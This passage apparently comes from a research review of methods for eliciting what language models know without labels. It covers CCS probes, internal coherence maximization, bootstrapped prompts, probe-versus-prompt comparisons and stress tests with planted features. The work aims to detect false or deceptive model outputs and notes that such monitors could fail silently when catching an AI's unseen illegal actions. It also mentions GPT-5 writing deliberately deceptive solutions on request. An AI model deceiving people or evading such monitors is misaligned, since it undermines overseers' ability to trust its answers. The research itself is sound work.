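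The choice of data also helped accuracy. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every training set in the 2022 experiments had equal numbers of each answer, so CCS may depend on that balance and not be truly unsupervised. Calibrating the zero-shot answers also relies on knowing the balance.

### How ICM searches for labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) gives up the probe and uses the model's own predictions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, score a set *D* of questions *xᵢ* and labels *yᵢ* by weighing the labels' mutual predictability, *P(D)*, against their contradictions, *I(D)*:

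*U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)*

*P(D) = sum over i of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled questions)*

*I(D)* counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct, or if one ranks reply A above reply B and the other ranks B above A. The weight *α* starts at 50, and the researchers lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

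Trying every set of labels is impossible for a realistic dataset, so *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses an approximate search based on simulated annealing, a standard technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck:

1. Label about eight questions at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another question, usually one that has a logical connection to a question already in the set. The search may also pick a labelled question again, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
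3. Put all the other labelled questions in the prompt and take the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If this label contradicts another, try each consistent combination for the two questions and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the new set if its score is higher. If the score falls by *d*, accept it with probability *e^(−d/T)*, where the temperature *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds.
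6. Return to step 2.

Log probabilities are never positive, so a new label lowers the score unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. With *α* = 50, a label that has no effect on the others lowers the score by 2.6 if the model gives it a probability of 0.95, and the search accepts it 77 per cent of the time at the starting temperature. If the probability is 0.60, the score falls by 25.5 and the search accepts the label 8 per cent of the time. ICM therefore tends to label easy questions first and leave hard ones until the prompt contains more examples.

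Unlike CCS, ICM also has a way to tell truth from its inverse, because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates this with four statements: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the same pair for writing correct code and cheating on the code's tests. Four of the 16 possible labellings are consistent. In one, honesty and correct code are more harmless, and in another, lying and cheating are. The first should be easier for the model to predict. In line with this, starting the search from wrong labels on a set of common misconceptions lowered the final accuracy only moderately, because the search corrected many of the early mistakes.

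### Labels as a prefix and labels as training data

To calculate each probability in *P(D)*, the program prompts the model with the other labelled questions, followed by question *i*. Each set of labels is therefore a candidate prefix. Changing one label changes the prompt for every other question, and the score is high when the model's answers under these prefixes agree with the labels. The search does not change the model's weights.

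Once the search ends, a researcher can use the labels in two ways. One is to keep as many as fit in the prompt as examples (160 for one of the tasks) and ask new questions after them, so that the whole method is prefix search. The other is to fine-tune the model on the labels and then ask questions without examples. Fine-tuning can change how the model processes every question, so a correct answer afterwards is weaker evidence that the original model held the answer in a form that a prompt could elicit.

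Wen and colleagues list long inputs as a limitation because the examples must fit in the prompt. For commercial-scale data, they replaced the prefix with fine-tuning, training models on most of the labels and having them predict the rest. They used this version to train a reward model (a model that scores replies) from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. An assistant trained against it scored about as well on average as one based on production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

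### ICM on four tasks

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model had to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, the model had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the last task, it had to decide which of two blog posts was written by a man.

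| Task | Zero-shot (%) | CCS probe (%) | ICM (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author gender | about 65 | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The supervised results use correct labels, except on Alpaca, where they use the judgments of individual annotators. The ICM and supervised figures appear to come from fine-tuned models for the first three tasks, but for author gender the labels were put in a prompt.

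The researchers also compared ICM's labels in a prompt with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. ICM's labels worked substantially better. The researchers suspect that even the mistakes in ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, this is good evidence that the search finds a concept the model already has, but that concept could be a widely held misconception.

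The source of the correct answers differs between the tasks. On Alpaca, the correct answer is the majority vote of four people, so the 68 per cent score measures how well the method predicts human opinion. A reporter that only simulated people would be ideal for this task. The author gender task is more informative because the answers come from the bloggers, and human judges got only 60 per cent right. A reporter that predicted people's guesses should score about the same as the judges, but ICM reached nearly 80 per cent.

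But zero-shot prompting already drew out most of the model's knowledge about the bloggers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeated the task for *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026) and found a zero-shot accuracy of about 75 per cent, ten points higher than in the original work. Prompts with correct labels reached about 78 per cent, so any search could gain only about 3 points. They don't know why the results differ but think the prompt format may be part of the reason.

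Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun". That poem was always the correct choice, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model can tell whether a poem contains the word, but nothing in the unlabelled data indicates that this is the distinction the researcher wants. The failure shows that ICM requires the intended concept to be salient to the model, given the wording of the task.

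### Which parts of ICM matter

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success simpler methods could reproduce. Their simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels them at random, half "True" and half "False". Four such examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example came within a point of prompts with correct labels. Overall, random labels recovered between 53 and 93 per cent of the gap between zero-shot prompting and a long prompt of correctly labelled examples.

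Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the examples must help in other ways, such as by showing the model what the questions look like and which words to answer with. A large gain over zero-shot prompting is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the truth, and so is the 4-point gain of CCS. The benefit from random examples also weakens an argument in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that near-chance zero-shot results make it less likely that Llama had seen the benchmarks in pretraining. A model can do badly without examples simply because the prompt doesn't make the format clear. On author gender, though, random examples made the results significantly worse.

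Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples in the next. They collected zero-shot answers to a random set of questions, then labelled a second set of questions using prompts that each contained eight of these answers, four "True" and four "False". They used 128 of the resulting labels in the final prompts. The consistent version also removes contradictions after each round. For a mathematics problem, it finds the proposed solution with the highest score. If that score favours "True", it marks every solution with the same final number as true and all the others as false.

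Consistent bootstrapping recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. Using only the most confident answers as examples added little after several rounds. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and logical consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, while the original researchers attribute most of its success to mutual predictability. The two views are closer than they seem, because bootstrapping chooses labels that the model predicts from other labels, which tends to raise *P(D)* even though bootstrapping never calculates it.

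The same pattern held when Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the labels. Random few-shot prompting recovered 62 to 96 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels, and consistent bootstrapping recovered 91 to 99 per cent. These experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to 50 to 55 per cent within one or two passes through the data. Labelling all the data once, before training, prevented the collapse but did not make the larger dataset useful. They did not run ICM on the larger dataset.

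They suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which it couldn't find by searching its existing knowledge. Matching supervised accuracy on 2,000 examples may therefore only mean that 2,000 labels are too few to teach the model much.

### Label leakage, replication and cost

ICM's result on TruthfulQA is less impressive than it looks, because the consistency rule reveals information about the correct labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule forces two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same correct label, so the search must mark all four true or all four false. If the model can rule out Rome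 because it is a capital, the rule makes the other three false too, including any the model couldn't label confidently on its own. The all-true labelling may also be harder to predict, because four different cities can't all be the biggest.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes the rule as only forbidding two different answers from both being true, which would need no labels. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky version in their own experiments for comparison, so label leakage also affects their TruthfulQA results.

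They also had trouble reproducing ICM, although they used its published code and confirmed their settings with the original researchers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65 per cent and drifted down to about 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at its peak would have given much better labels, but finding the peak requires correct labels. The original team reports that one of its members independently replicated the findings with different code and another model.

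A flaw in the prompts may have lowered every method's accuracy in the original experiments. The prompts ended with a space, but Llama usually treats a space as the beginning of the next word. It continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if there is a space at the end, it is more likely to continue with a number. Removing the space slightly improved zero-shot accuracy and improved accuracy with random labels more.

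ICM also takes a lot of compute. To check one label, it must run the model at least once for every question labelled so far, so *n* labels take at least about *n*²/2 runs, or roughly 33,000 for 256 questions and half a million for 1,000. Labelling 256 questions with the 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four H200 processors. The compute bootstrapping needs grows only in proportion to *n*, and it labelled 1,000 questions from the same dataset in about 40 minutes.

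### Searching over open-ended answers

ICM compares a few fixed labels, so it can't handle questions where the model has to write its own answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* uses a search that takes less compute for these questions. It starts with the model's answers to a set of questions. In each round, it keeps some of the answers as examples and has the model answer the other questions again with these examples in the prompt. Over many rounds, the answers should become easier to predict from one another.

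In the experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 GSM8K problems, and the researchers repeated the search with 100 different samples of problems. The best setting kept a quarter of the answers in each round. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 per cent, so many runs reached higher accuracy and then declined. The researchers think this may be over-optimization, in which the search settles on answers that are easy to predict but wrong. To limit it, they sampled half of the new answers using the original prompt. On 200 problems not used in the search, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

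Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4 per cent accuracy on this benchmark with its own prompts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the search mostly restored performance that a well-chosen prompt would have produced.

The same work tested whether agreement between answers can expose false ones. GPT-5 wrote two sets of solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, one honest and one deliberately wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But the honest solutions gained more probability than the deceptive ones when the weak model read the solutions in each group one after another instead of separately. This supports the idea that true answers help predict one another, at least when the false ones are errors that GPT-5 made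 on request.

Burns and colleagues argue that all methods that search for consistency among a model's outputs, including prompt-consistency training, are limited because the model learned to produce those outputs by imitating people. CCS was meant to avoid this limit by using the model's activations directly.

### Probes and prompts on the same data

In the table of ICM results, ICM beats CCS by 10 points on GSM8K and by 28 on TruthfulQA, but neither gap is a fair comparison of prompts with probes. The TruthfulQA result includes the leaked labels, and the GSM8K result compares a probe on a frozen model with a model that has had further training. Shrivastava and colleagues' results with the same 8-billion-parameter model allow a fairer comparison on GSM8K. Without fine-tuning, prompts with random labels reached about 61 per cent, and prompts with 16 correct labels about 68. CCS reached 67.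 The experiments used different prompts, but most of ICM's lead over CCS on this task probably comes from fine-tuning.

Shrivastava and colleagues also built a probe based on the idea behind ICM, which searches for labels that a probe can predict from one another. On a few datasets, it performed about as well as CCS and often came close to a supervised probe. They explain that both methods reward a wide separation between the two groups of activations, which CCS does through its confidence term. When both methods used a probe, then, mutual predictability worked no better than the simpler property that CCS uses.

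In 2026, Canavan and colleagues compared both kinds of method on GSM8K solutions, using the same model. They tested zero-shot, random, bootstrapped and correctly labelled prompts alongside random, unsupervised and supervised probes. The setup gives the probes a slight advantage, because the researchers used the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems and chose the sign of each unsupervised probe by its AUROC. Both choices require correct labels, which a bootstrapped prompt doesn't need. The researchers also warn that good results on benchmarks such as GSM8K can make a method look safer than it is. If people used such a method to detect an AI system's illegal actions that no human would notice, they would have no correct labels to test it on, and it could fail without anyone knowing.

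## Paired readings of activations and answers as the prompt varies

In the GSM8K experiments, probes and prompts had different inputs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in accuracy came from the method. Paired readings largely avoid this problem. A researcher asks an unmodified model a set of questions and, for each one, scores the model's activations with a probe and records what its answer implies. Repeating both readings with a new wording or context shows how much each depends on the prompt.

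### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A scoring method gives a number to every plausible answer to a question, and

*K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)*

If *K* is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method. *K* resembles AUROC but is computed separately for each question, so a method can't raise it by giving higher scores to all the answers to easy questions. Internal methods can use activations, while external methods can use only token probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

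Their internal method is a linear probe on the activations of a question followed by an answer. They compare it with three external methods:

- the probability of generating the answer after the question
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model picks "correct" over "incorrect" when a prompt shows it the question and a proposed answer

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

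| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, and *K* depends only on the order of the scores. But all the scores are below 0.5, so a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject both right answers.

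The full test used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was not among them, and had a larger model mark them all. The probe had the highest average *K* for all three models and all four subjects. On average, its *K* was 40 per cent higher than that of P(True), which was always the best external method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

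For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. This knowledge is hard to use because a probe can't generate answers. Average accuracy was 21.2 per cent with the model's default answers and 23.7 per cent when the researchers chose the sampled answer with the highest probe score. It would have been 32.0 per cent if the candidates had always included the correct answer.

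### How much of the gap a better prompt could close

Under this definition, the probe has to beat every external method, which includes every possible prompt. Gekhman and colleagues tried one P(True) prompt, with no worked examples. They didn't optimize their answering prompts either, and they acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better.

The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, while the external methods had no labels. The researchers removed training questions that could reveal test answers, so the probe can't have just memorized those facts. But it could have learned what distinguishes right answers to this kind of question. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a soft prompt trained on the same 2,000 questions.

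Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured the effect of a better prompt on a different task. They gave a model a list of premises and asked whether a candidate conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit. They tested the probe only on logical structures that were absent from its training data.

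Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. But the log probability of "YES" minus that of "NO" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. On average, this difference was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the cutoff below which the answer becomes "NO", so the cutoff was too low to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones.

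| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUROC of the answer score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's answers were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Its scores for the two words were as informative as the 4B model's.

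Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect on the 0.6B model as fitting a cutoff. The average score fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent. The AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples closed about four fifths of the gap to the probe's accuracy of 89.8 per cent, but only about 15 per cent of the gap to its AUROC.

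Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, where the external methods use those probabilities. Moving a cutoff can't change *K* either, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. A prompt could close the gap only by improving the ranking, which the four examples barely did.

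Other changes to a prompt can affect the ranking much more. When Villuri and colleagues asked for the letter B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. The P(True) prompt in *Inside-Out* also asks for a letter, with A for correct, so different labels might have changed the paper's *K*. Letting the 0.6B model reason in writing raised its accuracy to 90.2 per cent, about the same as the probe's. But written reasoning adds computation, so the activations didn't necessarily contain the answer beforehand.

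*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports large gaps between the accuracy of probes and of the model's answers on tests of truthfulness, bias and reasoning, but small ones on tests of knowledge. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the right answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose it only 13 to 27 per cent of the time and answered 60 to 68 per cent of all questions correctly. Probes chose it 38 to 51 per cent of the time and were correct on 78 to 89 per cent. The paper suggests that the model is biased towards definite answers. A prompt might correct such a bias more easily than it could supply a fact the model rarely generates.

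Some of a probe's advantage may also come from cues other than knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted whether a conclusion was correct better than a probe did (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818 for the 4B model). The wrong conclusions were often fragments. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such cues.

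A probe might also do well by detecting which questions are easy, and any capable model's activations could reveal that. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations, using questions on which the two models disagree. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on the other model's activations in all nine comparisons, though they were much less accurate than on the full set of questions. They had no advantage in mathematics. This supports the claim that activations contain factual information specific to the model, but a prompt might still elicit it.

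### Rewording the statement

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two readings stay reliable under changes that should not matter. They added typing errors or stray punctuation to true and false statements, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from Star Wars, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the truth value but leaves the facts involved unchanged. For each version, they compared a linear probe, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) and P(True) with six worked examples.

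They measured how unusual a statement was by its perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))*

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. More surprising text has a higher perplexity. The researchers then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means the method gets worse faster as statements become more unusual.

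With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements in True-False, a dataset of simple facts. All three got worse as the statements became more unusual.

| Dataset | Linear, 8B | Nonlinear, 8B | P(True), 8B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B | P(True), 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −2.22 | −1.36 |
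| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −1.77 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

(The main text of the paper swaps the slopes of the linear and nonlinear probes on True-False. These figures are from its detailed results.)

Haller and colleagues describe P(True) as less robust than the probes on True-False, but the slopes for the 8B model are too uncertain to settle this. With the 70B model, however, P(True) declines more slowly than either probe on all four datasets. The choice of layers may partly explain this. The researchers tested layers 16 to 28 and two near the end, which leaves out the middle of the 80-layer model. They also chose the best layer using the original statements.

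The type of change mattered too. Negation lowered the AUROC of P(True) but not that of either probe. Translation greatly hurt the nonlinear probe's performance without raising perplexity, so perplexity doesn't fully explain the drops in performance.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each version of the statements, so the decline can't come from using a probe fitted on clean text. They conclude that the model's knowledge itself is brittle. But worse probe performance shows only that the information has become harder to read from the last token's activation. The model might recover it if a prompt first asked for a corrected version of the statement, but the experiment did not test this.

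### Prefixes that mislead the answer

Other researchers fitted CCS probes on ordinary questions, then tested them on otherwise unchanged questions with one of four misleading sentences added. Two of the additions consisted of the question "What is the incorrect answer?", placed either before or after the original question. The other two came before the question and mentioned either the right or the wrong answer as one of the choices.

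UnifiedQA is a version of the language model T5 with extra training in answering questions. When the prompt began with the request for the incorrect answer, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85 to 27 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS fell only from 81 to 80 per cent. In a sense the model was following the instruction, because only true answers counted as correct. The original probe could still read the true answer from the activations.

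This didn't hold for every model or every addition. DeBERTa did worst. When the wrong answer came before the question, every method fell below 31 per cent accuracy, including CCS and a supervised probe. CCS was most stable on UnifiedQA and T5. Additions that lowered a model's zero-shot accuracy generally lowered the probes' accuracy too, but by less. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy had little room to fall, since it was only 52.4 per cent on the ordinary questions.

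A disagreement between the two readings is good evidence of a false answer only if there is some other reason to think that the model is giving false answers. On ordinary questions, CCS and UnifiedQA's answers disagreed 24 per cent of the time, and CCS was right in 51 per cent of those cases, about the same as guessing. When the request for the incorrect answer came first, they disagreed 70 per cent of the time, and CCS was right in 86 per cent of those cases.

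### Prompts that change what a probe finds

Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt for TruthfulQA questions given to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and fitted new probes for each version. The plain prompt gave a question and an answer, then asked whether the answer was true. A second version began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and not fall for common myths. A third presented this as an instruction to a Professor Smith, whose responses followed. A researcher might choose any of these prompts in good faith, unlike the planted words and opinions in the team's other experiments.

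With the plain prompt, the unsupervised methods had poor accuracy. Both longer prompts improved it, especially for the principal-component method and a clustering method. The instruction helped even when the prompt didn't mention the professor. The effect was less consistent on an instruction-tuned version of T5, and with the original T5 most results were at chance whatever the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't matter. This assumes that the model makes the same judgment under every prompt, but the instruction could change the judgment. For example, a model that has just processed a warning about myths may represent a common misconception differently. Their other argument, that consistency gives a researcher no principled way to choose between the prompts, is harder to answer. The team could tell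 which prompt worked better only because TruthfulQA has labels.

The text before a statement affects supervised probes too. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed relevant premises before an answer to a science question. If the question asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premises might state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that its winter includes December, which supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June". The researchers compared logistic-regression probes with the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect".

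| Reading of Llama 2 7B | Average score, no premises | Average score, supporting premises | Average score, contradicting premises | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 80 |
| Probe fitted without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 93 |
| Probe fitted with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 96 |

The model's answers and the probes both respond to the premises in the right direction, and the probes respond more strongly. But scrambled or unrelated premises, which should be irrelevant, moved the scores for the model's own answer and the probe fitted without premises about as much as the real premises did. They moved the score for the probe fitted with premises a little over half as much as the real ones did.

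Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance but was unaffected by the premises. When they shifted a premise's activation along the probe's direction toward "false", statements that followed from the premise scored up to about ten percentage points lower. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws conclusions from context. However, they measured the effect with the same direction, not in the model's answers.

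On the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them, partly because many of the wrong conclusions are implausible in themselves. For wrong conclusions that swap the roles of two things in a valid one, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. A high AUROC on the whole dataset therefore doesn't show that a probe detects whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

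### Truthfulness as a trait of the author

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers one explanation for the effect of the professor prompt. It hypothesizes that a model groups the writers of its training text into personas by shared features, and that some of these personas tend to make true statements. The model can then use signs of a truthful persona to predict whether a new statement is true, even on subjects where it hasn't seen that persona before. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and a synthetic setup.

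On this hypothesis, an instruction to avoid myths is evidence about who is writing, so it could make the distinction between true and false answers easier to read from the activations. Typing errors might have an effect for a similar reason, since careless writing is weak evidence of an unreliable author. But this explanation wouldn't easily account for the effect of translation, because a French sentence is no less likely to come from a careful author.

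The hypothesis also implies that if reliable-sounding authors write the true statements in a dataset, a probe could learn to detect the apparent author rather than truth. It could then fail on a false statement written in a reliable style. Including true and false statements by the same apparent author would help to show which of the two the probe detects.

### Combining a prefix with a probe

Because a prefix changes the activations, a researcher can combine the two methods by putting the same prefix before every statement, fitting a probe on the resulting activations, and keeping the prefix in place when scoring new statements. The probe can then detect the result of a computation triggered by the prefix, even if that result doesn't appear in the model's answer. The professor experiment is the most direct evidence that combining the methods can help.

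Changing the prompt doesn't always improve a probe. In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe on activations from the answering prompt performed similarly to one on activations from a prompt that asks the model to check the answer. A prefix may also make a probe worse, as happened with DeBERTa, at least when the probe was fitted without the prefix.

Combining the two methods also means that the researcher has to choose a prefix. Researchers who have labels can compare prefixes on held-out questions. Otherwise they have to choose by some other property, and a search over both prefixes and directions has more ways to satisfy that property than a search over directions alone. If the prefix is a trained soft prompt, a control with arbitrary labels would have to train the prefix and the probe together, since either could learn the task from the labels.

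## Stress tests with misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most datasets in the earlier experiments suit methods that work without labels. Truth is among the most prominent differences between the texts, about half of the answers are often right, and nearly every question has an answer. Stress tests remove one of these advantages at a time and measure how much worse a probe or prompt performs.

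### Planted words

Farquhar and colleagues planted a feature unrelated to truth. They made contrast pairs from film reviews by ending one copy of each review with the claim that its sentiment is positive and the other with the claim that it is negative. They added "Banana" to both copies for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. For each method, they fitted 50 probes to Chinchilla's activations, varying only the random seed.

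The unsupervised methods sorted the reviews well by sentiment before the extra words were added, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The principal-component and clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe fitted to correct labels still classified sentiment well.

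Samuel Marks, a researcher who studies truth probes, asked how CCS could find the planted word, since a probe that reads only a word shared by both completions has a high loss. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, answered that the probe reads the exclusive-or (XOR) of the planted word and the label "positive" or "negative". The table shows three coordinates of an activation before and after the usual normalization, which subtracts each group's average.

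| End of the text | Says "positive" | Says "Banana" | Exactly one of these | All three after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |

Normalization removes the first coordinate but not the third. A probe that multiplies the third coordinate by 10 gives the "positive" completion of every Banana review a score of 0.01 and the "negative" completion 0.99. For Shed reviews, the scores are reversed. Each pair of scores is confident and adds up to 1, so the CCS loss is almost zero, even though the probe classifies every Banana review as negative and every Shed review as positive.

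Truth is a combination of the same kind, since a completion is true when its label matches the review. Removing every combination that involves the label would also remove truth, so Shah saw no obvious way to fix the problem with more normalization.

This explanation requires the model to compute a combination that seems to have no use. Marks thought that implausible and tried to refute it by testing LLaMA-2-13B on statements about the locations of cities. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained "not". A linear probe detected almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", even after Marks normalized the statements with and without "not" separately. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe was at most 75 per cent accurate, which it could achieve by detecting whether either word was present. So the combination depends on what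 the model learned in training, but Marks found no fully satisfying explanation for it.

XOR features can also mislead a probe trained with labels. Let *t* be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let *c* be 1 or −1 depending on the context. Suppose the model represents *t* and the product *tc* equally strongly, and every training statement has *c* = −1. Then *t* and −*tc* are equal throughout training, so the probe weights them equally and computes *t − tc*. This is 2*t* in training, but 0 for every statement when *c* is 1. Real probes often do better. In Marks's data, a truth probe fitted on statements that began with "Alice:" worked well on those that began with "Bob:", which suggests that combinations such as *tc* are weaker than the features they combine. A probe fitted on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it.

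### A character's opinion

In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the word "Banana" with a stated opinion, a feature that real datasets are more likely to contain. They described a character, Alice, as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. They then gave a randomly chosen opinion of hers on each review and asked what the model thought. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

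The researchers note that a feature recording whether the two sentiment words in the prompt are the same would give identical results, so the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

A third experiment avoids this ambiguity, because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, as Alice would, while remaining accurate on other topics. The principal-component and clustering methods stayed accurate on companies and on other topics. The worked examples are a few-shot prefix, and they changed which feature a probe found, even though the researchers fitted new probes with the prefix in place.

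*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models can represent such beliefs separately from truth. The direction found by a probe for what people of a past era believed was almost at right angles to that of a truth probe. A researcher with suitable labels may therefore be able to separate the two, though CCS could return either. The paper also cautions that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

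### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, propose a way to remove planted features without knowing what they are:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group similar averages into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the "positive" and "negative" completions separately.
4. Fit CCS or another unsupervised probe to the result.

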